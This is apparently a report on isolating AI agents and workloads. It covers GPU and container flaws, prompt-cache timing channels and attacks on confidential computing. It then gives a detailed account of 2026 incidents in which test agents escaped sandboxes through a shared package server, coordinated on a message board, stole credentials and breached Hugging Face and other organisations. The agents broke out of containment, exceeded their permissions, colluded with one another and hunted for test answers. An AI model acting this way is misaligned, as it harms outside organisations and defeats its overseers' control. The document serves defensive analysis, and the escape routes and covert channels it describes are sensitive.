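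Renting a whole GPU protects a customer from bit flips caused by other customers, but it doesn't necessarily protect the host from the customer. The safest setup is to put the GPU in a VM with the IOMMU on. The attacks target the GPU's driver, which then runs inside the VM, so a customer who corrupts it should only gain control of a VM they already control.

### Flaws in GPU container software

Some routes from a GPU container to the host go through setup software rather than the memory chips. Containers normally can't access a GPU, so operators install NVIDIA's Container Toolkit to connect them. The toolkit has high privileges on the host while it sets up a container, so a mistake at that stage can remove the container's protection.

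In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz disclosed such a mistake, CVE-2025-23266, which it named NVIDIAScape. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reported that a malicious container could gain full control of its host. The flaw scored 9 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that it could seriously threaten managed AI cloud services. The risk was greatest where customers could supply their own containers, because taking over the host could expose every other customer's data and models on that machine.

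NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit and version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, a related management tool, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-29902* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no exploitation in its assessment of 18 July 2025, which is included in MITRE's public record of the flaw. The toolkit had a similar flaw in 2024, CVE-2024-0132. NVIDIA's first fix for it was incomplete, so the company released a second in 2025 under the number CVE-2025-23359.

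These flaws are easier to fix than Rowhammer, because operators only have to install new software. But three serious flaws in the same small component within about a year suggest that a GPU container is a poor barrier on its own. Running each customer's containers inside a separate VM is safer, especially for an agent that writes its own GPU code.

### One model, many customers

Most people who use a large model send prompts to a service, without renting a GPU themselves. The service uses one copy of the weights to process many customers' requests at once, because copies are expensive and a server that handled one request at a time would waste most of its computing power.

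The server saves work by batching, or processing several requests together. The GPUs must read the model's weights from memory to produce each token of a reply. In a batch, they can read the weights once for each token and use them for every request, so another customer's request adds relatively little work. The server keeps a separate set of intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for each conversation.

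No hypervisor separates these customers, and usually no container does either. Their prompts are in the memory of the same program, and the serving software must track which results belong to which customer. But customers can send only text and other data, so they have far fewer ways to interfere with each other than tenants who run their own code.

Prompt caching weakens this separation. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can compute the intermediate results for that text once and reuse them. This saves money, especially for agents, whose harnesses resend a growing conversation with every command. But a reply that starts unusually quickly can reveal that the server has recently processed the same text. If customers share the cache, one can test whether another has sent a particular prompt.

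*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used statistical tests of response times to detect prompt caching in real services. It found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches among all their users. The timings also revealed something about the design of one of OpenAI's models that the company hadn't made public. The leak is limited because an outsider can't read other people's prompts directly and has to guess the text first. It is more worrying for predictable documents, such as a standard form in which only a name or a diagnosis changes.

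The remedy is to keep a separate cache for each account or organisation. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers now do this, but that there may be a gap with gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass on requests from many customers to many model providers. If a gateway uses the same credentials for all its customers, a provider might treat unrelated people as a single organisation and let them share a cache. A gateway could avoid this by giving the provider a way to tell the gateway's customers apart.

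Separate caches for each organisation also don't isolate a company's own agents from one another. If two agents can both call a model directly and time its replies, one could in principle signal the other by getting the server to cache a particular prompt. The other would send the same prompt and check whether the reply came faster. Giving the agents separate accounts would help only if the provider separates caches by account. Turning caching off would be more reliable, but replies would be slower and more expensive.

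A flaw in the serving software might let an attacker alter the model or reach the host, which cached prompts don't allow. In August 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)* (2026) told operators to update Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's software for running models, because older versions had vulnerabilities. A serious enough flaw in such software could expose the weights and every customer's prompts, since it needs access to both. Some customers can keep their prompts separate by paying for a dedicated copy of a model, but the provider then has more servers to patch, each with another copy of the weights.

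## Hiding a workload from its host: confidential computing

Whoever controls the host of an ordinary virtual machine can read everything inside it, because the hypervisor that keeps tenants out of each other's memory can itself read all of that memory. A customer therefore has to trust the provider, its staff and all the software that runs with full rights on the host. An attacker who takes over the host gets the same access, so a developer that runs its model on rented machines depends on the provider's security to protect the weights.

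Confidential computing is hardware protection that stops a machine's owner, and other software on the machine, from reading a workload's memory. The customer no longer has to trust the provider with its data, but it must trust the company that made the processor. The usual form is a confidential virtual machine (VM).

### Starting a confidential VM

Suppose a developer wants to run a model on a rented server without letting the provider see the weights. It encrypts the weights, stores them in the cloud and keeps the key on its own server.

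The provider's hypervisor creates the VM, and the processor assigns it an encryption key that no software on the host can read. The processor encrypts the VM's data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back. If the hypervisor reads that memory, it gets only scrambled data, or ciphertext.

Encryption hides data but doesn't stop the host from overwriting it. The processor therefore also checks who owns each page, a small block of memory. AMD's processors record each page's owner and the owner's permissions in a table, and block the hypervisor from writing to the VM's pages. According to *Mior* (2026), encryption keeps the data confidential and the table protects its integrity.

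As the VM starts, trusted hardware or firmware measures its initial software by computing a hash, a short number that would be different if even one bit of the software had been changed.

The next step is attestation, in which the hardware provides signed evidence of which software the machine has started. The developer's server sends the VM a random number. The trusted hardware or firmware puts this number and the measurement into a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The random number shows that the report is new. The developer then checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected one, and checks that the processor's firmware is up to date.

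The developer's server sends the key for the weights only after attestation, over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM. The VM then decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts the model. *BOLT* (2025) describes the same order for GPUs and other accelerators, with attestation first and the data owner's keys afterwards.

A valid attestation report covers only how the VM started. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attestation doesn't prove that an agent is honest or that nobody has compromised the software since then.

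### Processors and GPUs that offer it

| Technology | What enforces the protection | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The processor, with a security co-processor that sets up the ownership table and signs reports | An optional feature also hides the ciphertext from the hypervisor |
| Intel TDX | The processor, with trusted firmware that controls the VM's page tables | Reports depend on a signing program from Intel |
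| Arm CCA | The processor, with a small layer of trusted firmware | Abdollahi and colleagues could find no commercial processor with it and used prototypes |
| NVIDIA confidential computing | The GPU, together with a confidential VM | Encrypts data on its way between the processor and the GPU |

A confidential GPU depends on the confidential VM that controls it. The VM's attestation supports the GPU's, according to researchers quoted by SecurityWeek, so a flaw in Intel's or AMD's protection can undermine NVIDIA's as well.

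For AI workloads, most of the slowdown comes from moving data, because the GPU itself calculates as fast as before. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most queries and almost none for larger models and longer texts. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 processed text 4% to 8% more slowly, and that the slowdown shrank with larger batches.

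Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without protection on one machine with the newer B200 GPUs (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*). Protection reduced throughput by about 1% to 3% with well-configured software, but by 30% to 40% with standard software. They attribute the slowdown partly to a fixed delay for each operation that involves the host, and partly to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Larger batches make the fixed delay a smaller share of each step's time. If protection adds 1 millisecond to each step, for example, a 10-millisecond step takes 10% longer, but a 50-millisecond step takes only 2% longer.

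Asad and Grunseid work for a company that specialises in confidential computing, as do some of Zhu's team. But Chrapek's team, led from the university ETH Zurich, got similar results on the H100, so the low figures are probably about right for well-configured systems. They don't apply to every model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a delay that users would notice and recommended measuring each model separately.

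### Protecting weights and supervisors

Confidential computing can keep weights safe even after a neighbour or an agent has broken into the host. An intruder with full control of the hypervisor should find only ciphertext in the VM's memory. A stolen password to the weight store is also much less useful, because the file is encrypted and the developer releases the key only to a VM with the right measurement. To get the weights, an agent would have to attack the server that holds the key or the list of measurements that the server accepts, so both need strong protection.

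Confidential computing doesn't protect model weights from an attacker who gets inside the VM through a flaw in the model server, because the VM has to decrypt the weights to use them. For the same reason, a developer shouldn't run an agent's commands in the VM that holds the weights.

The same hardware can protect the software that checks an agent's actions and keeps its logs. If this supervisor runs in the agent's own VM, an agent that gains control of the kernel can switch it off or change the logs. If it runs on the host, an agent that escapes to the host can do the same. In November 2026, Abdollahi and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, presented a prototype that puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs. An operator can get much of this benefit with ordinary hardware by running the supervisor on a different physical machine, but every check then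 has to cross the network.

### Attacks through the host's software

An agent that had taken over a host could try to break a confidential VM by software alone. Researchers published several such attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP in 2026:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What failed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | The host, with two instruction streams running on one core | The VM's integrity, so the host could run its own code inside | Processor updates in July and October 2025 |
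| Fabricked (April) | The host's software | Memory protection and attestation | Firmware updates |
| Mior (November) | The hypervisor, the start-up firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Memory protection and attestation | Firmware dated August, with a further update for server makers due in December |
| Skyfall (November) | The hypervisor | The secrecy of data in the VM | Processor update dated August, with a further update for server makers due in November |

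The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that the researchers who discovered StackWarp advised operators to consider turning off the second instruction stream for sensitive VMs. AMD rated the flaw medium severity. Tom's Hardware reports that the team behind Fabricked said the attack succeeded every time and needed no physical access.

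The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, though on only one type of processor. It would be harder for an agent to use than the other attacks, because it requires more than control of the hypervisor. Skyfall requires less control than Mior. Its discoverers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, but they had modified that VM to make the key easier to catch. *SKYFALL* traces the leak to data left in the processor's cache and to gaps in AMD's fixes for earlier flaws.

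Customers can partly protect themselves by refusing to send keys to a machine whose attestation report shows old firmware. That check is reliable only if the key that signs the report stays secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their signing keys.

These attacks make confidential computing a weaker barrier than its description suggests, but it is still worth having. An agent that breaks into a host running ordinary VMs can immediately read everything in them. If the VMs are confidential, the agent needs a second flaw that the provider hasn't yet fixed.

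### Attacks by people with access to the machine

In 2025 researchers disclosed three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that place a small circuit board called an interposer between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM work only with DDR4, an older type of memory, but TEE.fail works with DDR5, which current servers use.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment and requires control of the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes. The TEE.fail researchers extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that counted as fully up to date, and could use it to sign false reports for unprotected software. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation check with a report from a different computer while their own GPU ran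 unprotected. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

The underlying weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so someone watching the memory can recognise repeated values and gradually work out what they mean. An earlier Intel technology for personal computers avoided this weakness but protected only 512 MB of memory. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel gave up some of the earlier technology's guarantees. Intel has indicated that it can't fix the weakness by updating existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust new hardware isn't realistic.

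DDRop, an attack from September 2026, exploits another missing guarantee, that the processor is reading the latest data and not an old encrypted copy. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the interposer costs under $200 and that the researchers read and changed a protected VM's memory on an up-to-date Intel system. They could also replace a VM's measurement, so that a VM under their control passed as a trusted one. The effect on AMD's processors was more limited.

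Neither AMD nor Intel promises to stop such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* takes much the same position on Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also calls physical attacks out of scope. Both companies repeated this position after DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

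Schneier objects that confidential computing should protect against physical access. He has a point, because it is sold as a way for customers to avoid trusting the provider, whose staff can open the machines. The manufacturers' position is more reasonable for a large cloud with locked and guarded buildings than for a network that anyone can join with a server at home.

An AI agent can't fit a circuit board to a server, so these attacks matter less for containing an agent than for keeping people from stealing weights. But a thief doesn't need to enter the developer's data centre. With an attestation key from a server of their own, they might get the developer's key server to accept an unprotected machine as safe. To prevent this, developers can release keys only to a list of processors that they know are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, or checks on a machine's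 location, and say that several blockchain projects are introducing them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure customers that a confidential VM is running in a data centre, while *TEE Anchor* adds an organisation's endorsement to the manufacturer's.

### A report from the right machine, a connection to the wrong one

A weakness reported in July 2026 affects customers who check attestation reports over TLS, the standard method of encrypting internet connections. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a customer could verify a legitimate server but send encrypted data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless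 Systems' product Contrast.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a blog post from a company in the confidential computing business, argues that the hardware still works as intended. According to the post, the server produces the attestation evidence before the connection's final encryption key exists, so the evidence can't be used to verify that key. Developers can fix this by changing the protocol in software, which is easier than fixing a flaw in a processor. A group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is working on a fix. Until it is ready, a developer could send the key for its weights to the wrong machine even if every processor works as intended.

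### What the provider can no longer inspect

A provider can't search a confidential VM's memory for stolen weights or attack software, or copy the memory for investigators after an incident. A criminal who rented a confidential VM would get the same privacy as a hospital, and so would an escaped copy of a model running on an account opened under a false name.

How much oversight confidential computing removes depends on the customer. A developer that runs its own agents in confidential VMs can still read their commands and logs, so only the provider is unable to monitor them. The danger is greater when the customer is malicious, or when an agent has rented the machine without its developer's knowledge, because then nobody responsible can see what the machine is doing.

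The provider still sees a good deal from outside. It knows which account rented the machine and who pays the bill. It can measure the server's power use, how long its GPUs are busy, and how much data it sends and to which addresses. The provider probably can't tell from these records whether a server is running a model legitimately or running a stolen one, but it could see that a new customer had suddenly rented hundreds of GPUs or was sending out a file the size of a large model.

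A host can sometimes learn more about a confidential workload than the customer would like. TDXRay, for example, traces which parts of its memory an Intel confidential VM uses. AMD's notice on the method, *TDXRay*, classes such leaks as known and outside what SEV-SNP protects. AMD also describes PowerHooK, an attack that recovers parts of encryption keys from power readings, as another way to exploit known flaws. Providers shouldn't rely on leaks like these to detect misuse, since customers have good reason to want them closed.

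The provider can still stop the machine. Abdollahi and colleagues note that the host allocates resources, schedules the VM and can delay or suppress its work. Deleting a confidential VM is no harder than deleting an ordinary one. Confidential computing therefore lets the provider shut down a workload but removes some of the evidence it would use to decide when to do so.

### Proving facts about a hidden workload

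Attestation could restore some of that evidence. A customer could give the provider a signed report showing that its VM had started an approved model server, without revealing the weights or anyone's prompts. Someone would first have to examine the server's software and publish its measurement.

Other proposals add information to attestation reports about what a VM can reach. MICA, an extension to Arm's trusted firmware described by Abdollahi and colleagues, lets a VM specify which other VMs it may communicate with and whether it may share memory with the host. The firmware enforces these rules and includes them in the attestation report. An outsider could then confirm that two agents' VMs had no direct link without reading the data in either, though the agents might still signal each other through shared hardware.

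It is much harder to prove what a general-purpose system is doing. A model server has the same measurement whether its users are writing poems or attack software. One possible solution is a filter in the measured software that checks requests inside the VM and reports only suspicious ones. The provider would then have to trust that the filter is accurate, and customers would have to accept that some of their requests might leave the VM.

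Physical attacks threaten these proofs less than they threaten the customer's secrecy, because the provider is checking the customer, and a cloud customer normally has no access to the data center. A customer might sign a false report with a key taken from another server, but the provider knows which processors it owns and can reject reports from any others.

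## Shared services, credentials and network rules in the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got out of a test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. They got out mainly through a server that OpenAI had given their sandboxes for installing software. Nobody has reported that they defeated a hypervisor or read another virtual machine's memory on the way.

### What isolated sandboxes still share

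An agent that writes software usually needs to install packages written by other people. If its sandbox has no internet access, the operator can provide a package server, which downloads packages from public collections and caches them for all the sandboxes. The sandboxes get their packages from this server, so the operator can control in one place what software comes in.

The sandboxes often log in to this server with the same credential, since managing thousands of separate passwords is a nuisance. The operator then can't tell from the server's log which sandbox did what, or shut out one agent without shutting out all of them.

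Sandboxes may also run in the same cluster, a group of machines under common management software, usually Kubernetes. This software is a small control plane of its own, which assigns containers to machines and supplies the passwords the containers need. Anyone with administrator rights over it can start a container on any machine in the cluster and give that container access to the machine's files.

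A firewall rule typically lists the services that a sandbox may contact. But if an agent can get one of those services to send requests on its behalf, the list no longer describes what the agent can reach:

what a sandbox can reach = the permitted services + everything those services can reach

The same reasoning applies to each service further along the chain. If a package server is on the internet, a sandbox that can connect only to that server may therefore have nearly as much access as one with no firewall.

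Shared services can also connect sandboxes to each other. Even if an operator blocks all traffic between 1,200 sandboxes, a folder that all of them can write to still links all 719,400 pairs. Agents that share such a folder don't need the slow covert channels that researchers have built out of caches and GPUs.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do there. In its example, an agent's permissions specified which part of a reservation system it could call, but not whose reservations it could act on. Network rules control only whether the agent can reach the system. An agent that has to download packages needs to reach the package server, but doesn't need write access.

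### A message board on a package server

OpenAI ran its training and test sandboxes as containers. Its package server ran Artifactory, made by the software company JFrog, on OpenAI's own installation. According to OpenAI's technical report, many of the sandboxes shared one login. Some could also view internet pages through a web cache, a separate server with central rules about what they could fetch.

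On 12 May, an agent in a training run couldn't get a file it needed for its task. It left a note on the package server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day, agents in other runs were finding notes like this and adding their own. The shared login already allowed this, so they didn't need to exploit a security flaw. The notes gradually became a message board where agents exchanged requests and discoveries.

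By 26 May, agents had drawn partly on information on the board to find a flaw that let them reach the internet through the package server. On the same day, other agents used the web cache, a permitted route, to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models and datasets. They logged in with access tokens that were already exposed on the internet. The web cache therefore let agents change things on outside sites as well as read them. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack.

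A month later, on 26 June, agents used the shared login and another flaw to gain administrator rights over the package server. They created their own accounts there and could run commands on it.

### The warnings

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this at the time.

| Date | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and internet access that the rules forbade | Nothing that stopped it |
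| 27 June | Scanning of the internal network, which they traced to agents using the package server | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | Unauthorised accounts and other signs of a takeover, after the package server had crashed | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of access rights that belonged to the package server | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert |

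The June decision is the hardest to defend. The responders had correctly identified both the message board and the agents' use of the server to get at other machines, and stopping would have meant losing one test run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff on call judged a stop unnecessary. The May sighting also never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they didn't realise that the message board existed or what it meant. The company accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signs.

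On 4 July, so many agents were using the server so heavily that they accidentally crashed it. Nobody looked closely enough to find the administrator accounts until after the crash. A smaller or less active group of agents might have kept its access for longer.

### Back on the internet in two days

The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new runs and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. Less than two days later, agents were reaching the internet through the server again. Removing the shared login also didn't stop them from restarting the message board, because they used a part of the server that accepted new folders without any login.

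OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which fixed them in version 7.161.15. According to JFrog's release notes, cited in ToolsLib (2026), several of the flaws together could be critical if the server allows anonymous access. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for production systems. OpenAI's server evidently allowed some, because OpenAI reported that anyone could read parts of the cache.

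On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the VMs that their sandboxes ran in. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls worked as intended and blocked it, but the agent got out through the package server instead. In its first public statement on the incident, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated because installing packages was the only network access it allowed.

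### Why the agents wanted to get out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and OpenAI had given some agents far more computing time than its customers get. As they ran out of legitimate approaches, many agents began to search for the answers. About 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198 unsolved ones.

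The agents' written reasoning suggests that they expected Hugging Face to have datasets containing solutions. Many already had the secret code that counted as a correct answer, but they had read online that the test also checked how a model had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the solutions that the agents spent days attacking Hugging Face to find couldn't have improved their scores.

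Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, summarises Redwood's investigation with METR, which evaluates AI models. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's road-ahead post, some agents refused to take part and at least one objected on the board.

The board made the agents much more dangerous than they would have been alone. On 10 July, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The package server kept what the agents had learned after their temporary sandboxes were gone, so ending that agent's run afterwards wouldn't have kept the tokens from agents that hadn't started yet.

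The server could also have carried harm into sandboxes. From 9 July, agents replaced a trusted container image (the stored files from which a container starts) in the server's cache with one of their own. Any sandbox that later requested the trusted image would have run the agents' image instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

### A customer's application on Modal

The agents needed somewhere on the internet to work from, and they used a container on Modal, a cloud platform that runs customers' code. One customer had deployed an application there that compiled and ran code from anyone without requiring a login. Agents gained full control of that customer's container on 9 July and used it to relay requests and store data. On 12 July, they used stolen credentials to connect it to Hugging Face's private network.

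*A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that Modal's platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way" and that no other customer's workloads were affected. Modal has an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's report is consistent with it. The agents attacked an application that its owner had left open. They were looking for an internet connection that OpenAI didn't control, and the application's container already had one, so they never needed to leave it.

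The agents also used four accounts on outside services, again with credentials that the account owners had exposed. According to OpenAI's July statement, they used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

### Forty-one workers at Hugging Face

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets users upload to show previews and answer searches. The programs that do this, called workers, have to open files from strangers. On 11 July, the agents uploaded datasets that exploited unknown flaws in this processing, first to read passwords from a worker and then to run commands on it.

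The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers and gained full control of at least one host. They used a worker's credentials to get another secret, which gave them administrator access to one of the company's clusters. In another cluster, they started a container with access to its host's files. They also obtained passwords for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running their first command on a single worker to controlling hosts and clusters in less than 13 hours.

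The workers needed strong isolation because they handled untrusted files, and credentials to fetch data and store results. Once an agent controlled a worker, the worker's isolation mattered much less than the access its credentials gave. A stronger barrier between the worker and its host would have prevented some of the damage, but probably not the theft of passwords, which the workers held legitimately.

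The damage to customers seems to have been small. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). An attacker with the same access who wanted to spread malicious software could have done far more damage.

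Hugging Face itself detected the attack, using a system that sorts security alerts with language models. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The models that attacked the company had been running without such safeguards. Hugging Face did the analysis on its own machines instead, using GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

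### Administrator access to an OpenAI cluster

The agents had meanwhile gone further into OpenAI's own network. On 13 July they stole the key that the package server used to sign logins, which let them forge an administrator's login at any time. They also left copies of this material in the cache, where agents running a different model found it on 19 July and also gained administrator access. Deleting every sandbox from the earlier test would not have prevented this.

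In a separate run that day, agents used a kernel flaw to get from the package server's container to the machine underneath. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, points out that the flaw had been public for weeks and that OpenAI hadn't fixed it when it rebuilt the server. The agents then gained administrator rights over the cluster. Before the kernel attack succeeded, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also used ordinary cloud commands and stolen credentials to create load balancers (services that direct internet traffic to a group of servers), which may have exposed part of the internal network to the outside.

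Most of this happened after the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, had full control of the host by 15:59 and had started their own privileged container soon after 16:35. OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. That is a reasonable time for a human team to investigate an odd alert on a Sunday, but the agents took less time to get from a package server to a cluster.

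The public account of that day comes almost entirely from OpenAI, although the security company CrowdStrike checked its key findings. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Containment on 20 July

In the first hours of 20 July, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts and six containers that agents had created, and disabled 311 sections of the package server that had served as message boards. Later that day, they found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' stored files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. From this, OpenAI learned that its models were behind an attack Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

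OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off the sandboxes' outbound network access. It required every sandbox in that environment to run in a microVM, and it blocked and then removed the package server. This was 55 days after agents first reached the internet through that server.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents on any of those 55 days, because their commands came from models on inference servers it controlled, but it first had to recognise that there was something to stop. Even then, it took time to find everything. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, and two days later it stopped all training and inference with the model itself. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version that was still handling a little traffic.

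Turning off the models also couldn't remove what they had left elsewhere. The agents had installed a program on Hugging Face's workers that kept fetching new commands, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines to be sure the program was gone.

Removing the package server is probably the most important of OpenAI's technical changes. MicroVMs make it much harder for an agent to attack the machine underneath, but 1,200 agents in perfect microVMs could still have written to the same message board and reached the internet through the same server. OpenAI's new rules forbid high-risk sandboxes any internet access, including "transitive" access through another service, and put separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster. If a task needs web content, the sandbox can use only a cached service.

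OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which hadn't covered these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI developed those monitors with knowledge of the incident. An alert alone would not have been enough, as the June alert had shown. Under the new procedure, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

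### The barriers that failed and those that held

At the two companies, the agents breached applications (the package server and the dataset workers), containers and cluster management. From inside some sandboxes, they also took control of the surrounding VMs. OpenAI's report describes no case of an agent getting from a VM into the hypervisor or copying a model's weights. If Modal's account is right, the barrier between a cloud platform's customers also held.

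The package server belonged to OpenAI and served only OpenAI's sandboxes, so sharing machines with other companies had very little to do with the escape. Moving everything to dedicated hosts would hardly have helped. The damage came from sharing within one company, where people tend to be less careful because everything on the network belongs to the company.

The incident wasn't loss of control by the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because OpenAI could stop the agents and did. It still led OpenAI to rebuild a cluster, withdraw a research model and delay other training. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot".

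### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic has had similar trouble. On 30 July it announced that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 outside systems ran it. Package distribution also played a part at OpenAI, where agents had got out through the package server. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

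Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Green mentions a milder case at Google, in which its Gemini model attacked some websites.

The reported fault at Anthropic, unlike at OpenAI, was in how people had configured the tests. No isolation technique can help if the rules permit contact with the wrong target, and a model told to attack a practice system may have no reliable way to tell it from a real one. The simplest precaution is to run such tests without any outside network access, so that a wrong address can't connect the model to an outside system.

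OpenAI had two further cases. In one, a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI paused the model and described the case publicly on 20 July.

The other, in September, involved DNS, the system that converts website names into network addresses. Almost every program uses it, so operators often leave it open when they block other traffic. But a DNS lookup can reach a server run by anyone on the internet, and it can carry a little data. OpenAI filtered DNS, but on 20 September an agent in a training run got past the filter and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

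OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Accounts of the reason differ. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI responded much faster than it had in May, although the agent seems to have done much less. The case is awkward for the company because it had been working on tighter network rules for two months.

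### The incidents by failed layer

| Incident | Layer that failed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 12 May | Shared login and write access to the package server | Agents in separate runs exchanged messages |
| OpenAI, from 26 May | Package server and web cache | Access to the internet |
| Modal customer, 9 July | The customer's own application, which had no login | A base for attacks on others |
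| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Dataset processing, then containers and cluster credentials | Code on 41 workers, stolen passwords and source code |
| OpenAI, 19 July | Package server's container and kernel, then cluster management | Administrator access and 956 secrets read |
| OpenAI, made public 20 July | Sandbox of a pre-release model | A post on GitHub |
| Anthropic, from April | Configuration of security tests | Three organisations breached |
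| Meta and Google | Separation of tests from real systems | Attacks on real systems or websites |
| OpenAI, 20 September | DNS filter | Contact with an outside chatbot |

Most of the failures on this list involved services, credentials or settings, and none involved a hypervisor. This doesn't prove that hypervisors are strong enough, because agents used the easiest route available. As companies close off package servers and stray credentials, later agents may turn to harder routes. Researchers showed that this is possible when they found PwnEscape with a model's help.

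The list is also certainly incomplete. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies mostly investigate and report their own incidents, and METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

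### Whether sandboxing can be enough

There are good reasons to think OpenAI simply built a bad sandbox. Green writes that OpenAI's security team saw the message board in May and did nothing, and acted in July only because the server had crashed. Much of what went wrong had easy, familiar remedies. If the sandboxes had had read-only access to the package server, it would have been hard to use as a message board. If a separate machine had downloaded the packages and the server had had no internet connection, nothing in the sandboxes could have reached the internet through it. This second measure would, however, have slowed down researchers who needed a package that nobody had downloaded yet.

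OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined several flaws nobody knew about. This is true of the package server, but the kernel flaw on 19 July was already known, and the agents at first needed no flaw to use the message board.

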